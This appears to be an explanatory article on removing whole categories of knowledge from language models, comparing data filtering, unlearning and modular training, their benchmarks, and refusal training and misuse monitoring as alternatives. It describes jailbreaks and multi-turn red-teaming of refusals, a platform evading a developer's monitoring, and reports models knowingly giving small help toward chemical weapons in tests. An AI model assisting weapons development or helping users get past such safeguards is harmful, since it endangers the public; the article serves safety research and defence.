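# Removing whole categories of training data from a language model

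## What does it mean to remove a category of text from a trained model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes prose, answers questions and produces code. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, and it learns about nearly every subject that people write about. Category removal aims to leave a model without the knowledge carried by one whole class of that text. Much of the research concerns dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, making vaccines and making biological weapons require some of the same knowledge. The field takes much of its vocabulary from earlier work on deleting personal data from trained models.

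### How a model learns from text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Jumps" might become "jump" and "s". The model's basic operation is next-token prediction, in which it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write, it chooses a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections between its many simple processing units. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026).

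Training means adjusting these numbers. At each position in a document, the training program checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and turns the answer into a penalty called the loss. For a passage of $T$ tokens, in the notation of *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), it is

$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

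where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is everything before it, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigned. A correct token that the model rated 50% likely adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one that it rated 1% likely adds about 4.6. An algorithm then calculates which way to move each parameter to make the loss a little smaller, moves them by tiny amounts, and goes on to the next batch of text.

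Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model trains on massive amounts of varied text and code. It produces a "base model" and often needs more computing power than any other stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of specially chosen data. In its simplest form, it uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, and only the text differs. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but it leaves the model's knowledge in place.

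### Why there is no text to delete

Training leaves behind only the final values of a model's parameters. The model does not store its training documents as files, so its developer could delete them all and the model would work exactly as before. Models can reproduce some passages nearly word for word, but the parameters that encode those passages also serve other purposes.

When a language model trains on a report about a chess tournament in Tbilisi, the report shifts a great many parameters by tiny amounts. Those shifts improve the model's predictions about chess openings, but also about Georgian place names, dates and the grammar of news reports. Millions of later documents then move the same parameters again. There is no simple way to subtract the report's contribution afterwards, because every later adjustment started from values the report had already changed. *Natively Unlearnable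 Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) calls this entanglement, meaning that any parameter may carry the influence of several sources. Entanglement affects hazardous subjects too, since the same weights encode legitimate academic competence and potentially dangerous capability, according to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026).

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) contrast a model with a database, where an administrator can find an entry and delete it. They point out that one can treat the training data as a database only before training turns it into parameters.

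### Forget set, retain set and reference model

Researchers describe a removal task with two sets of text. The forget set represents the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents the knowledge to keep. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives a formal version, in which $D$ is all the training data, $D_f$ is the forget set, and the retain set $D_r$ is the rest of $D$. If $A$ is the training procedure, the ordinary model is $A(D)$ and the reference model is $A(D_r)$, which is trained from scratch in the same way but without the forget set. Removal succeeds to the extent that the treated model behaves like the reference model. Terms vary between papers. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses "unlearn set" and "retrained model", and others call retraining the "gold standard".

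Chess is a harmless example of such a category, and OpenAI's GPT-4 did have chess games in its pretraining data, limited to players rated 1800 or higher (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). *ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how much "all text about chess" might include. The 28.1 million documents gathered for its chess-playing language model included 17.5 million games from one website, another 3 million between computer programs, 3.2 million puzzles, about 8,000 books, 140,000 forum posts, and transcripts of videos. To find chess text in general web collections, Feng, Luo and colleagues kept documents that contained the word "chess" and then ran a classifier, a program that scores a text for membership of a category, over the first 2,000 characters of each.

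Someone who wanted a model without chess could use the same tools to discard the text that Feng and colleagues kept. Some game records would be hard to catch, though. One in the collection, from a 1966 Soviet championship, contains names, a place, a date and a string of moves, but not the word "chess", so a forget set built by keyword alone would miss it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of forget data is central to what a method can be expected to remove.

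The retain set is harder to write down, because it covers everything else. It includes draughts, Soviet history and the biographies of people who happened to play chess. It may or may not include the Elo rating system, which rates players in chess and some other games. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, argue that the retain set in effect defines the forget set, since deciding what must survive also decides where forgetting stops. Either set can consist of test questions instead of documents. Chess puzzles with known solutions would work for the forget set, and an ordinary general-knowledge test would cover much of the retain set.

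How much the reference model would know about chess depends on what the remaining text gives away. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) sorted 2 million synthetic children's stories into 48 topics and trained small models with some topics left out. They then measured how far into its training an ordinary model, trained on all the stories, had reached the same loss. A model that had seen no stories from the topic "A Deadline or Time Limit" still predicted them as well as the ordinary model had 65% of the way through its training. Predicting a story about a deadline mostly takes knowledge of English and the conventions of children's stories, and a model can learn both from the other topics. A model trained without chess would likewise predict much of a newspaper report on a tournament fairly well, but would fail to predict the moves.

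There are two possible standards for removal. Roland and colleagues define the ideal as a score of zero on the forgotten topic, which even a model that never saw the topic does not reach. The usual, more modest standard is to match the reference model. But a safeguard has to limit what the model can do with the dangerous subject, so matching the reference model would not be enough if that model could still do a good deal with it.

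In practice, the reference model seldom exists. Qiu and colleagues consider complete retraining generally infeasible for large language models, because the datasets are so large and outside auditors cannot access proprietary ones. Many experiments therefore work at a smaller scale, where researchers fine-tune a model on new material and then try to remove it. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, did this with paired harmful and benign answers, and for comparison fine-tuned a "retain-only" model on the benign answers alone. The retain-only model stands in for the reference model and takes less compute than full retraining. However, removing fine-tuned material is a weaker test of category removal than it looks, because material added in a short final stage may not be as thoroughly mixed into the parameters as knowledge from pretraining.

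### Three routes, and what each costs

Filtering removes the chosen text from the data before training. It requires the full training collection, a way to recognise the category, and a complete training run. Recognising the category takes little computation compared with training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered dual-use biology out of the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. Their filter used less than 1% of the computation that training took, and ran for about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Filtering therefore adds little computation for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. A developer who already has a model would have to pay for pretraining again, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions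 of US dollars. Each training run also produces only one model, so a company that wanted one version with virology for vetted laboratories and another without it for the public would have to train twice.

Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, without training it again from the start. It needs the model's parameters and samples of text for the two sets, but not the original training collection, which for many models nobody outside the company can obtain. Most methods continue training with a new objective. In the form that *Causal Routing for Unlearning* gives, the algorithm looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise

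$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\ell_f(\theta)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell(\theta)]$$

The term on the left is the average over the forget set of a loss $\ell_f$, designed to fall as the model gets worse at that text. The crudest choice is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, which trains the model to make bad predictions about chess. The term on the right is the ordinary loss on the retain set, which serves to preserve the model's other abilities, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This approach takes far less computation than pretraining, but Ghosal and colleagues note that methods of this kind often damage unrelated abilities or leave part of the target behind. Several research groups have also found that later training can restore the knowledge.

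Developers can also plan for removal by building the model so that a part can be taken out. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved some of those parameters for biology. Text labelled "biology" could change only the reserved parameters. After training, the researchers set these to zero, and the model kept most of its knowledge of other subjects. This is a form of gradient routing, which steers what a model learns from labelled text into chosen parameters so that a developer can remove them later. It slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%, measured in computation. Roland and colleagues instead attached a small extra module for each sensitive subject. Their method uses the same amount of training computation however many versions a developer wants, so for five versions it took a fifth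 of what filtering would have needed.

Building a model so that a category can be removed later requires labels, which can be imperfect, and control over pretraining. Someone who downloads a conventional finished model cannot go back and reserve parameters in it. The evidence also comes from small models. The largest that Roland and colleagues trained had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. The different approaches can be combined. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* describes moving hazardous knowledge into separable parts of a model called experts, removing those parts, and then applying light unlearning to the remaining parameters.

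### Documents, knowledge and willingness

"Removing chess from a model" can mean several things. One is removing the documents about chess from its training data. A developer with a good archive can check whether a given file was in that data. But a model can output information that was never in its training data. When Ghosal and colleagues retrained a model without a particular Wikipedia article, it still got some of that article's facts right, because it could infer them from other articles. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can delete every document containing a phone number and the model may still produce that number, because it has learned from other documents what phone numbers look like.

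Removing a category may mean removing knowledge, in the sense of what the model can do, such as find the best move, explain a rule or predict the next line of a game record. Researchers measure this with test questions or with the loss on text the model has not seen. This sense matters most for a safeguard against dangerous use, but Bogen and colleagues consider it the least tractable. They argue that a developer can exclude a specific paper from the training data, but that there is no obvious way to turn an open-ended aim, such as removing the concept of how to synthesise a toxic molecule, into a task for an algorithm. This is a strong objection to promises of complete removal. It is a weaker objection to an experiment that fixes a set of questions in advance and reports how much worse the model does on them, provided that nobody mistakes the questions for the whole category.

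Removing a category may also mean stopping the model from outputting what it has learned. A model that has learned chess and then been trained to refuse the subject will not suggest a move, although its parameters still encode the game. Roland and colleagues class both refusal training and filters that check a model's answers before the user sees them as restrictions on output that leave the underlying capability intact.

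Researchers disagree about how to classify unlearning. Its developers generally aim to remove the knowledge itself. Bogen and colleagues class most of the methods used on language models as "suppression" of outputs, alongside filters, because the methods make unwanted text less likely without guaranteeing that the information is gone. Kale and Harris treat unlearning as only a candidate for removing a capability, because current methods may just obscure it. They would also like unlearning to stop a model from using a concept harmfully while still letting it use the concept for good ends. For example, a model might teach chess to a beginner but not help someone cheat in a tournament. Such a model has to know chess, so this goal is distinct from category removal, even though papers on both use the word "unlearning".

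## How does removing a category differ from removing individual examples?

Work on removing data from trained models began with requests from individuals. Since 2018, Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right, with some exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. A company can delete a customer's row from a database, but it may also have trained a model on that row. Researchers often assume that the right covers the model too, although Bogen and colleagues stress that the question is still open. Deleting the model would satisfy any request, but it would also discard what the model learned from thousands of other people. Retraining from scratch for each request would be very expensive. Researchers therefore looked for cheaper methods of example removal, which means undoing the influence of particular listed items.

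### The exact standard

Cao and Yang introduced the idea of machine unlearning in 2015. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), they placed a layer of sums between the training data and the learning algorithm, so that deleting a record meant updating only a few sums. For example, if a spam filter depends only on how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail, its owner can subtract one message's words from the counts and get exactly the filter that would have existed without that message. This method doesn't work on a neural network because it has no such counts to correct.

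*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), a training method in which each record can affect only part of the system. SISA splits the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers. Within a shard, it adds the data slice by slice and saves the parameters before each new slice. To delete a record, the developer retrains only that shard's model, starting from the parameters saved before the record's slice was added. With 20 equal shards, a deletion takes at most about a twentieth of the computation needed for full retraining.

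SISA is meant to satisfy what researchers call exact unlearning. In notation close to that of Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, the standard is

$$\Pr[\,U(A(D), D_f) \in S\,] = \Pr[\,A(D \setminus D_f) \in S\,] \quad \text{for every set } S \text{ of possible models}$$

where $U$ is the removal procedure, and $D$, $D_f$ and $A$ are the training data, the forget set and the training procedure, as before. The left side describes models that trained on everything and then went through removal. The right side describes reference models, which never had the records. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so two runs on identical data give different parameters, and nobody can demand that the treated model equal one particular reference model. The standard requires instead that every group of possible models be equally likely either way.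 The two kinds of model are then statistically indistinguishable, and no test of the finished model could reveal whether it had ever trained on the deleted records.

Even SISA meets this standard only if people do not choose their deletion requests in response to the published model, as *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. Weaker versions of the standard let the two probabilities differ slightly, but *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) still describes formal guarantees for language models as elusive.

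### Why the standard does not carry over

The formula requires the forget set, $D_f$, which a deletion request normally supplies, though its limits can be unclear. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a company that is asked to remove someone's pictures from an image model's training data should also remove family photos, or photos in which the person is in the background. Even then, the request identifies a person to start from. Some categories come with a list too. Every picture in an image classifier's training data has a label, so the forget set for "dog" is every picture with that label. Nobody has labelled the internet's text in this way, so someone has to decide what the category includes.

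Removing a category also eliminates most of the retraining that SISA saves. One customer's record is in a single shard, but text about chess would be in all of them, so every shard would need retraining, mostly from an early slice. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists simultaneous requests across several shards as a weakness of the method, and removing chess would amount to millions of requests at once.

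If a developer had a perfect list of documents about the category and retrained the model without them, the new model would meet the exact standard by definition. It might still have the knowledge, because other documents repeat or imply it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and the model can produce images that look like Mickey Mouse.

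Some knowledge is not in any single document. Bogen and colleagues note that someone could work out formulas for toxic molecules from an ordinary school chemistry course in which every lesson is harmless. A developer can therefore remove every document on a list of dangerous texts and still leave that ability in the model. Removing the ability would mean changing what the model learned from text that no one would list, and removing the whole course would take out far more knowledge than anyone intended.

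The two aims can call for different models. Suppose a model has less chess knowledge than the reference model. It fails the exact standard, because the unusual gap is evidence of tampering, but it is an improvement for someone who wants chess gone. Shkabrii and colleagues use both targets in the same experiments. On some tests, they aim for the score of a model retrained without the forget set. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test that stands in for hazardous knowledge, they aim for 25%, the score from guessing.

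### Removing data and controlling outputs

Bogen and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to a change in what models produce. Early research dealt mostly with classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels such as "cat" and "dog". Removing a picture from the training data might change which label the classifier chose, but not the list itself. Generative models can output almost anything, so people began to expect unlearning to control their outputs as well as remove the influence of data. Bogen and colleagues argue that achieving one of these goals does not achieve the other.

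The law can require a company to remove data or only to hide information. If a company used someone's data without consent, it may only have to remove that data, even if the model can still infer things about the person from other people's data. Hiding the information would not be enough. In a 2019 case, by contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to hide certain search result links in member states, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.

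Removing data does not fully determine what a model will output, partly because users supply information too. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's records. A user types in that person's address and age, and the model, which has learned from the records of similar people, correctly infers a health condition. A user can also paste a removed text into a prompt and ask the model to reason about it. Even a harmless explanation can be misused, since it may be the one piece that somebody with bad intentions was missing. Removal may also damage knowledge that nobody meant to touch. Bogen and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not expect a model that can do "everything but X". They compare such a model to a general-purpose computer that can run every program except the harmful ones.

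The problem of later use applies to every safeguard on a model. An output filter can't prevent someone from misusing an innocent answer either, so the problem is no reason to prefer filters to category removal. The point about prompts matters mainly when a user already has the removed text and needs help understanding it, because a user without the text can no longer get it from the model. Bogen and colleagues accept that unlearning may make some unsafe outputs less likely, and they recommend judging it by whether it is a reasonable effort towards a specific purpose. Their argument rules out a guarantee of safety, but experiments are needed to measure how much protection removal gives in practice.

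### How researchers test each aim

The cleanest test of example removal is *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which uses 200 fictional authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers fine-tuned language models on all 200 and then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. Since no other text mentions these fictional authors, the researchers knew exactly where the models' knowledge of them came from. They could also make a reference model by fine-tuning another copy on only the remaining authors.

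To compare the two models, they calculated a "truth ratio" for each question $q$ about a forgotten author:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat{a} \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

The numerator is the average probability that the model gives to a set $\mathcal{A}$ of wrong answers, and the denominator is the probability of a reworded correct answer $\tilde{a}$. The exponents correct for answer length. A low ratio means that the model favours the correct answer. As a practical stand-in for the exact standard, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the ratios from the treated model and the reference model could plausibly come from the same distribution. A p-value below 0.05 means that the two models are easy to tell apart.

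None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 when removing two authors. That is a poor result because two authors provide only 40 questions, and a test that small can miss real differences, which makes it easier to pass. With more authors to remove, some models matched the reference model on this measure, but they produced gibberish. Removal also damaged other knowledge. In one run, scores fell sharply for the other invented authors, fell less for real authors, and hardly changed for general facts about the world.

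TOFU tests removal alone and assumes that the material to remove has already been found, as Maini and colleagues acknowledge. They deliberately chose obscure people because they expect people to use the right to be forgotten mostly for documents that are rare in the training data. They ask what it would mean for a model to forget a former US president or a pop star. A category such as chess or virology is much more like the president than like an obscure person, because documents about it are not rare.

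*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests eight removal methods on real text, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, and judges them by six criteria. The owner of the text wants the model not to copy it, not to answer questions about it, and not to reveal that it was in the training data. The company running the model wants it to keep its other abilities, and wants the method to handle large removals and repeated requests. Most of the methods reduced copying and knowledge to some degree, but only one avoided severe leaks about what had been in the training data. A model can leak this by predicting the removed text too well, which shows that it has kept something, or by predicting it much worse than similar text it has never seen, which shows that the text was removed.

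MUSE therefore contains both aims, which require different results. The retain set for the novels is a fan-written wiki about the same stories, so a model can learn a good deal about Harry Potter without the books. Xu and colleagues report that a model retrained without the novels still scored 28.9 out of 100 on questions about them, measured by overlap with the correct wording. Some of that will be chance overlap of common words. A score of 28.9 is right by the exact standard but too high for someone trying to remove the subject. Unlearning with a reversed loss brought the score to 0, but the resulting model also scored 0 on questions about the wiki, where the retrained model scored 74.5.

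Tests of whole domains, such as WMDP, use no reference model and count correct answers regardless of where the knowledge came from. This is a better way to test a safeguard, but it gives up the control that makes TOFU's results easy to interpret. Kale and Harris add that in all three benchmarks the forget and retain sets contain unrelated facts or texts. They think this suits deleting records, but not their own goal of blocking only a concept's harmful uses.

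### The Harry Potter experiment

The best-known case falls between removing examples and removing a category. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter books. As in example removal, they started with a list of specific texts, the novels (about 2.1 million tokens), and their stated objective was to approximate a model retrained without the listed text. They then added a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about the books. A model retrained without the novels could still learn about the characters from the many reviews, summaries and fan fiction on the internet, but Eldan and Russinovich announced that they had erased the model's ability to "generate or recall Harry Potter-related content", which describes a category.

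They rejected reversing the loss on the books, because most of the words in a novel have little to do with its subject. In a sentence where Harry introduces himself, a reversed loss would mainly teach the model to forget what follows "my name is". What they needed, for each position in the books, was the word that a model which had never read them would predict. They estimated it in two ways. They trained a copy of the model further on the forget set and noted which words it now rated higher. They also had GPT-4 help to build a dictionary of about 1,500 distinctive terms with bland replacements ("Quidditch" became "Skyball"), and ran the original model on the rewritten text. They combined the two sets of scores as

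$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Here $v_{\text{baseline}}$ holds the original model's scores for every possible next token, and $v_{\text{reinforced}}$ holds the copy's scores. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers the scores of only those tokens that the extra training made more likely, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the reduction. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to predict the highest-scoring generic token after the original text.

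Eldan and Russinovich's attempt to remove the Harry Potter novels from a language model took about one hour on a single graphics chip, compared with more than 184,000 chip-hours for the original training. A "familiarity" score, based on how the model completed 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on general tests fell only slightly. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model described a British actor, writer and director. They found some leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, but said that none went beyond encyclopedia-level knowledge. They also warned that the method might unintentionally remove the Wikipedia article on the books. Encyclopedia-level knowledge is harmless to an author who wants only the novels removed, and losing it is damage, but someone removing the whole subject would want that knowledge removed too.

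They released the model and invited others to test it. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, asked it ten simple questions and got two explicit mentions of Harry Potter, one of which credited the series to Terry Pratchett. This small, informal trial was enough to show that the claim of erasure was too strong. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the model more thoroughly. Its familiarity score stayed below the original model's even in Spanish and Russian, so the change was more than a block on particular English phrases. But it answered trivia questions about as well as the original, and slightly better when it had to write short answers. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score overstated the method's success, because a high score requires the distinctive names, which the method had trained the model to avoid.

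The model also lost knowledge it should have kept. Lynch and colleagues found that it did worse on questions about English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports that it answered that there is no book series called "Harry Potter". Yet it could still answer trivia questions about the books. The experiment changed the model's writing about Harry Potter much more than its knowledge of the subject.

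Fiction may also be easier to remove than other kinds of text. Eldan and Russinovich point out that the novels are full of invented names, which their method could replace. Textbooks have fewer such names and contain ideas that the method may not remove.

### Two levels of forgetting

Xu and colleagues put the distinction into definitions. Instance-level forgetting removes a specific statement, such as "Ron is 16 years old". Domain-level forgetting removes the knowledge tied to a subject, such as Harry Potter. For a domain $q$, they assume a function $\phi$ that assigns every text to a subject, and define a "real" forget set of matching texts in the training data, together with an "ideal" one:

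$$D_f^{\text{real}} = \{x \in D \mid \phi(x) = q\}, \qquad D_f^{\text{ideal}} = D_f^{\text{real}} \cup \{x' \notin D \mid x' \sim x \text{ for some } x \in D_f^{\text{real}}\}$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that two texts carry the same information, such as when one paraphrases the other. The ideal set therefore includes text that the model never saw, which nobody could list in a deletion request.

The boundary between the levels is not fixed, since a person is in effect a very small category. Xu and colleagues class TOFU as instance-level. Maini and colleagues had called it "entity level" because it removes everything about a person, and used "instance level" for removing the answer to a single question.

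Since nobody can collect the ideal set, Xu and colleagues approximate it with text from the model itself. For a statement, the model writes paraphrases. For a domain, it names relevant people and concepts and writes about them until new samples add little variety. On TOFU with two authors removed, adding paraphrases to the official questions raised one unlearning method's p-value from 0.08 to 0.92 with no loss of general ability, but another's rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. The gains were smaller with Harry Potter. The generated text was about half the length of the novels and often preserved more of the wiki knowledge, but the best score on the wiki questions was only about 21, against 74.5 for the retrained model.

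The definitions also leave part of the problem unsolved. Xu and colleagues still treat a model retrained without the real set as the most feasible gold standard, although it may have plenty of the knowledge in the ideal set. The ideal set expands from one document at a time, each already in the domain, so it leaves out the school chemistry course, where no lesson belongs to the category but many lessons together lead to the dangerous conclusion.

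## Why remove dangerous knowledge rather than train the model to refuse?

Developers already have cheaper ways to stop a model from helping with biological weapons than removing a category of training data. They can train it to decline such requests, run classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. All of these control access to knowledge the model still has. The argument for removing the knowledge is that access controls sometimes fail, and that users of an open-weight model can disable them.

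### The risk that developers describe

The argument matters only if models contain knowledge worth withholding, and OpenAI and Anthropic both believe that theirs do. In OpenAI's safety framework, a model rated "High" could provide "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" who want to create biological or chemical threats, according to the company's definition as quoted by BGR. OpenAI's o3 model stayed below this level. In July 2025 the company began treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). A year later it gave the same rating to all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, in the safety report published with them, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

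Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and "CB-2" if it could in effect replace rare experts, whose scarcity Anthropic regards as the main obstacle to new kinds of weapon. Anthropic placed its Mythos 5.1 model at CB-1 but below CB-2, with some uncertainty. It had written that this judgement was much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties.

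*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind gave its models lower ratings, placing Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Gemini 3 Pro did reach an earlier alert level, and both models got precautionary safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the "Tracked Capability Levels" that the company added in April 2026, which trigger assessment and mitigation before a model reaches the critical level.

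These ratings concern what a model could do, and there is much less evidence about what people manage to do with one. Marshall and colleagues summarise a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work relevant to virology, some with help from mid-2025 language models. The models made no statistically significant difference overall, though they seemed to help with some individual steps. So many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and developers have since released much stronger models. National security experts are more worried than the trial alone would justify. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. They saw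 the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors. Category removal would hinder these actors most, because they would have to learn from the model.

### How refusals fail

A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, so it must recognise every dangerous request, however the user disguises it. Users can try to get past its refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #32* made this argument for unlearning in 2024, when it introduced the WMDP benchmark. It proposed unlearning as another layer of defence, using a method called CUT that retrained a model to behave like a novice in the dangerous subject, so that a successful jailbreak would reveal little. CUT targeted whole topics because a precise collection of hazardous text could itself be leaked or stolen. The Center acknowledged that the removed knowledge could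 be restored, and that CUT therefore did not solve the problem for open-weight models.

Newer models still fail to refuse some harmful requests. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapon development in some tests where they operated a computer.

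Refusals are also getting more reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing models with prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity that other AI models had written to break earlier versions. Astra refused at a high rate, even though half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. In another test, attackers could adapt over several turns, and Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt in a series. This standard is demanding because a model that resists each attempt with probability $p$ resists all $n$ with probability $p^n$ if the attempts are independent, which is about 37% for $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$. OpenAI ran these tests without its product classifiers, which make jailbreaks much harder. Closing an attacker's account also helps, because it keeps $n$ small.

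Marshall and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio built BioTIER, a benchmark that tests refusals in biology without jailbreaks. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them when the user is an ordinary member of the public, and should answer the other 144, which are harmless. The researchers put each prompt to 52 models ten times, and a panel of three language models judged whether each response contained what the user had asked for. Refusal rates on the hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered every prompt on one topic, which the researchers do not name. That topic accounted for over 40% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models answered.

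Refusal rates also changed after release. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the hazardous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. A user who is refused by one model can also try another. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 prompts. Marshall and colleagues conclude that one model's strict policy gives incomplete protection while capable permissive models are available. Category removal has the same limit, because a user can still go to another developer's model that has the knowledge.

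A refusal test can't show whether knowledge has been removed from a model. BioTIER counts a wrong answer the same as a right one, so a model that knew nothing about the subject but answered anyway would look dangerous. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on the information users could get, not as a measure of how much the model would actually help them.

### Open-weight models

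The argument for removal is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer gives up control of them at release. People can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't screen its answers with a classifier, close a user's account or inspect records of use. They can also change the model's parameters to weaken its refusals. The developer still controls what the model learns before release, which is why O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering training data as a safeguard for open-weight models.

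Even before anyone tampered with it, the strictest open-weight model in BioTIER, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, refused only 47.1% of the hazardous prompts. Marshall and colleagues note that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones but are steadily improving. As they improve, the lack of other safeguards matters more. A closed model would pose the same problem if someone stole its parameters.

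### Monitoring closed models

When people use a closed model, their requests pass through servers run by the developer or a partner, so the developer can refuse requests, look for patterns across conversations and change its rules quickly. SecureBio has run BioTIER regularly since October 2026. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7% a week later, while its refusal rate on hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. Anthropic had adjusted the safeguards around the model. A developer who had removed too much biology from the model itself could not have corrected the mistake by adjusting safeguards.

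Monitoring also has limits, as five cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) show. One began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered a virus in ways that might make it more harmful. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that keeps no record of conversations. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform also used other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

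Removing dangerous knowledge has an advantage because it does not require identifying the user or relying on records. For closed models, though, it is an extra safeguard behind several others, and its value depends on how often those fail.

### What experts would lose

All five cases involved working scientists. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on a dangerous virus. The classifiers kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic judged to have given limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study planning. In another case, the stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The last two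 cases concerned venoms and toxins with plausible medical uses. Anthropic's classifier let most of that work through by design, because it was meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

Much of Claude's help to these scientists came from its general skill in analysing data, designing studies and writing. Filtering out text about weapons would leave those skills in place, and experts can supply the specialist facts themselves. One of the scientists also drew on Claude's knowledge of the scientific literature, so removal would make Claude less useful to them, but if the removal were narrow, the loss would probably be small.

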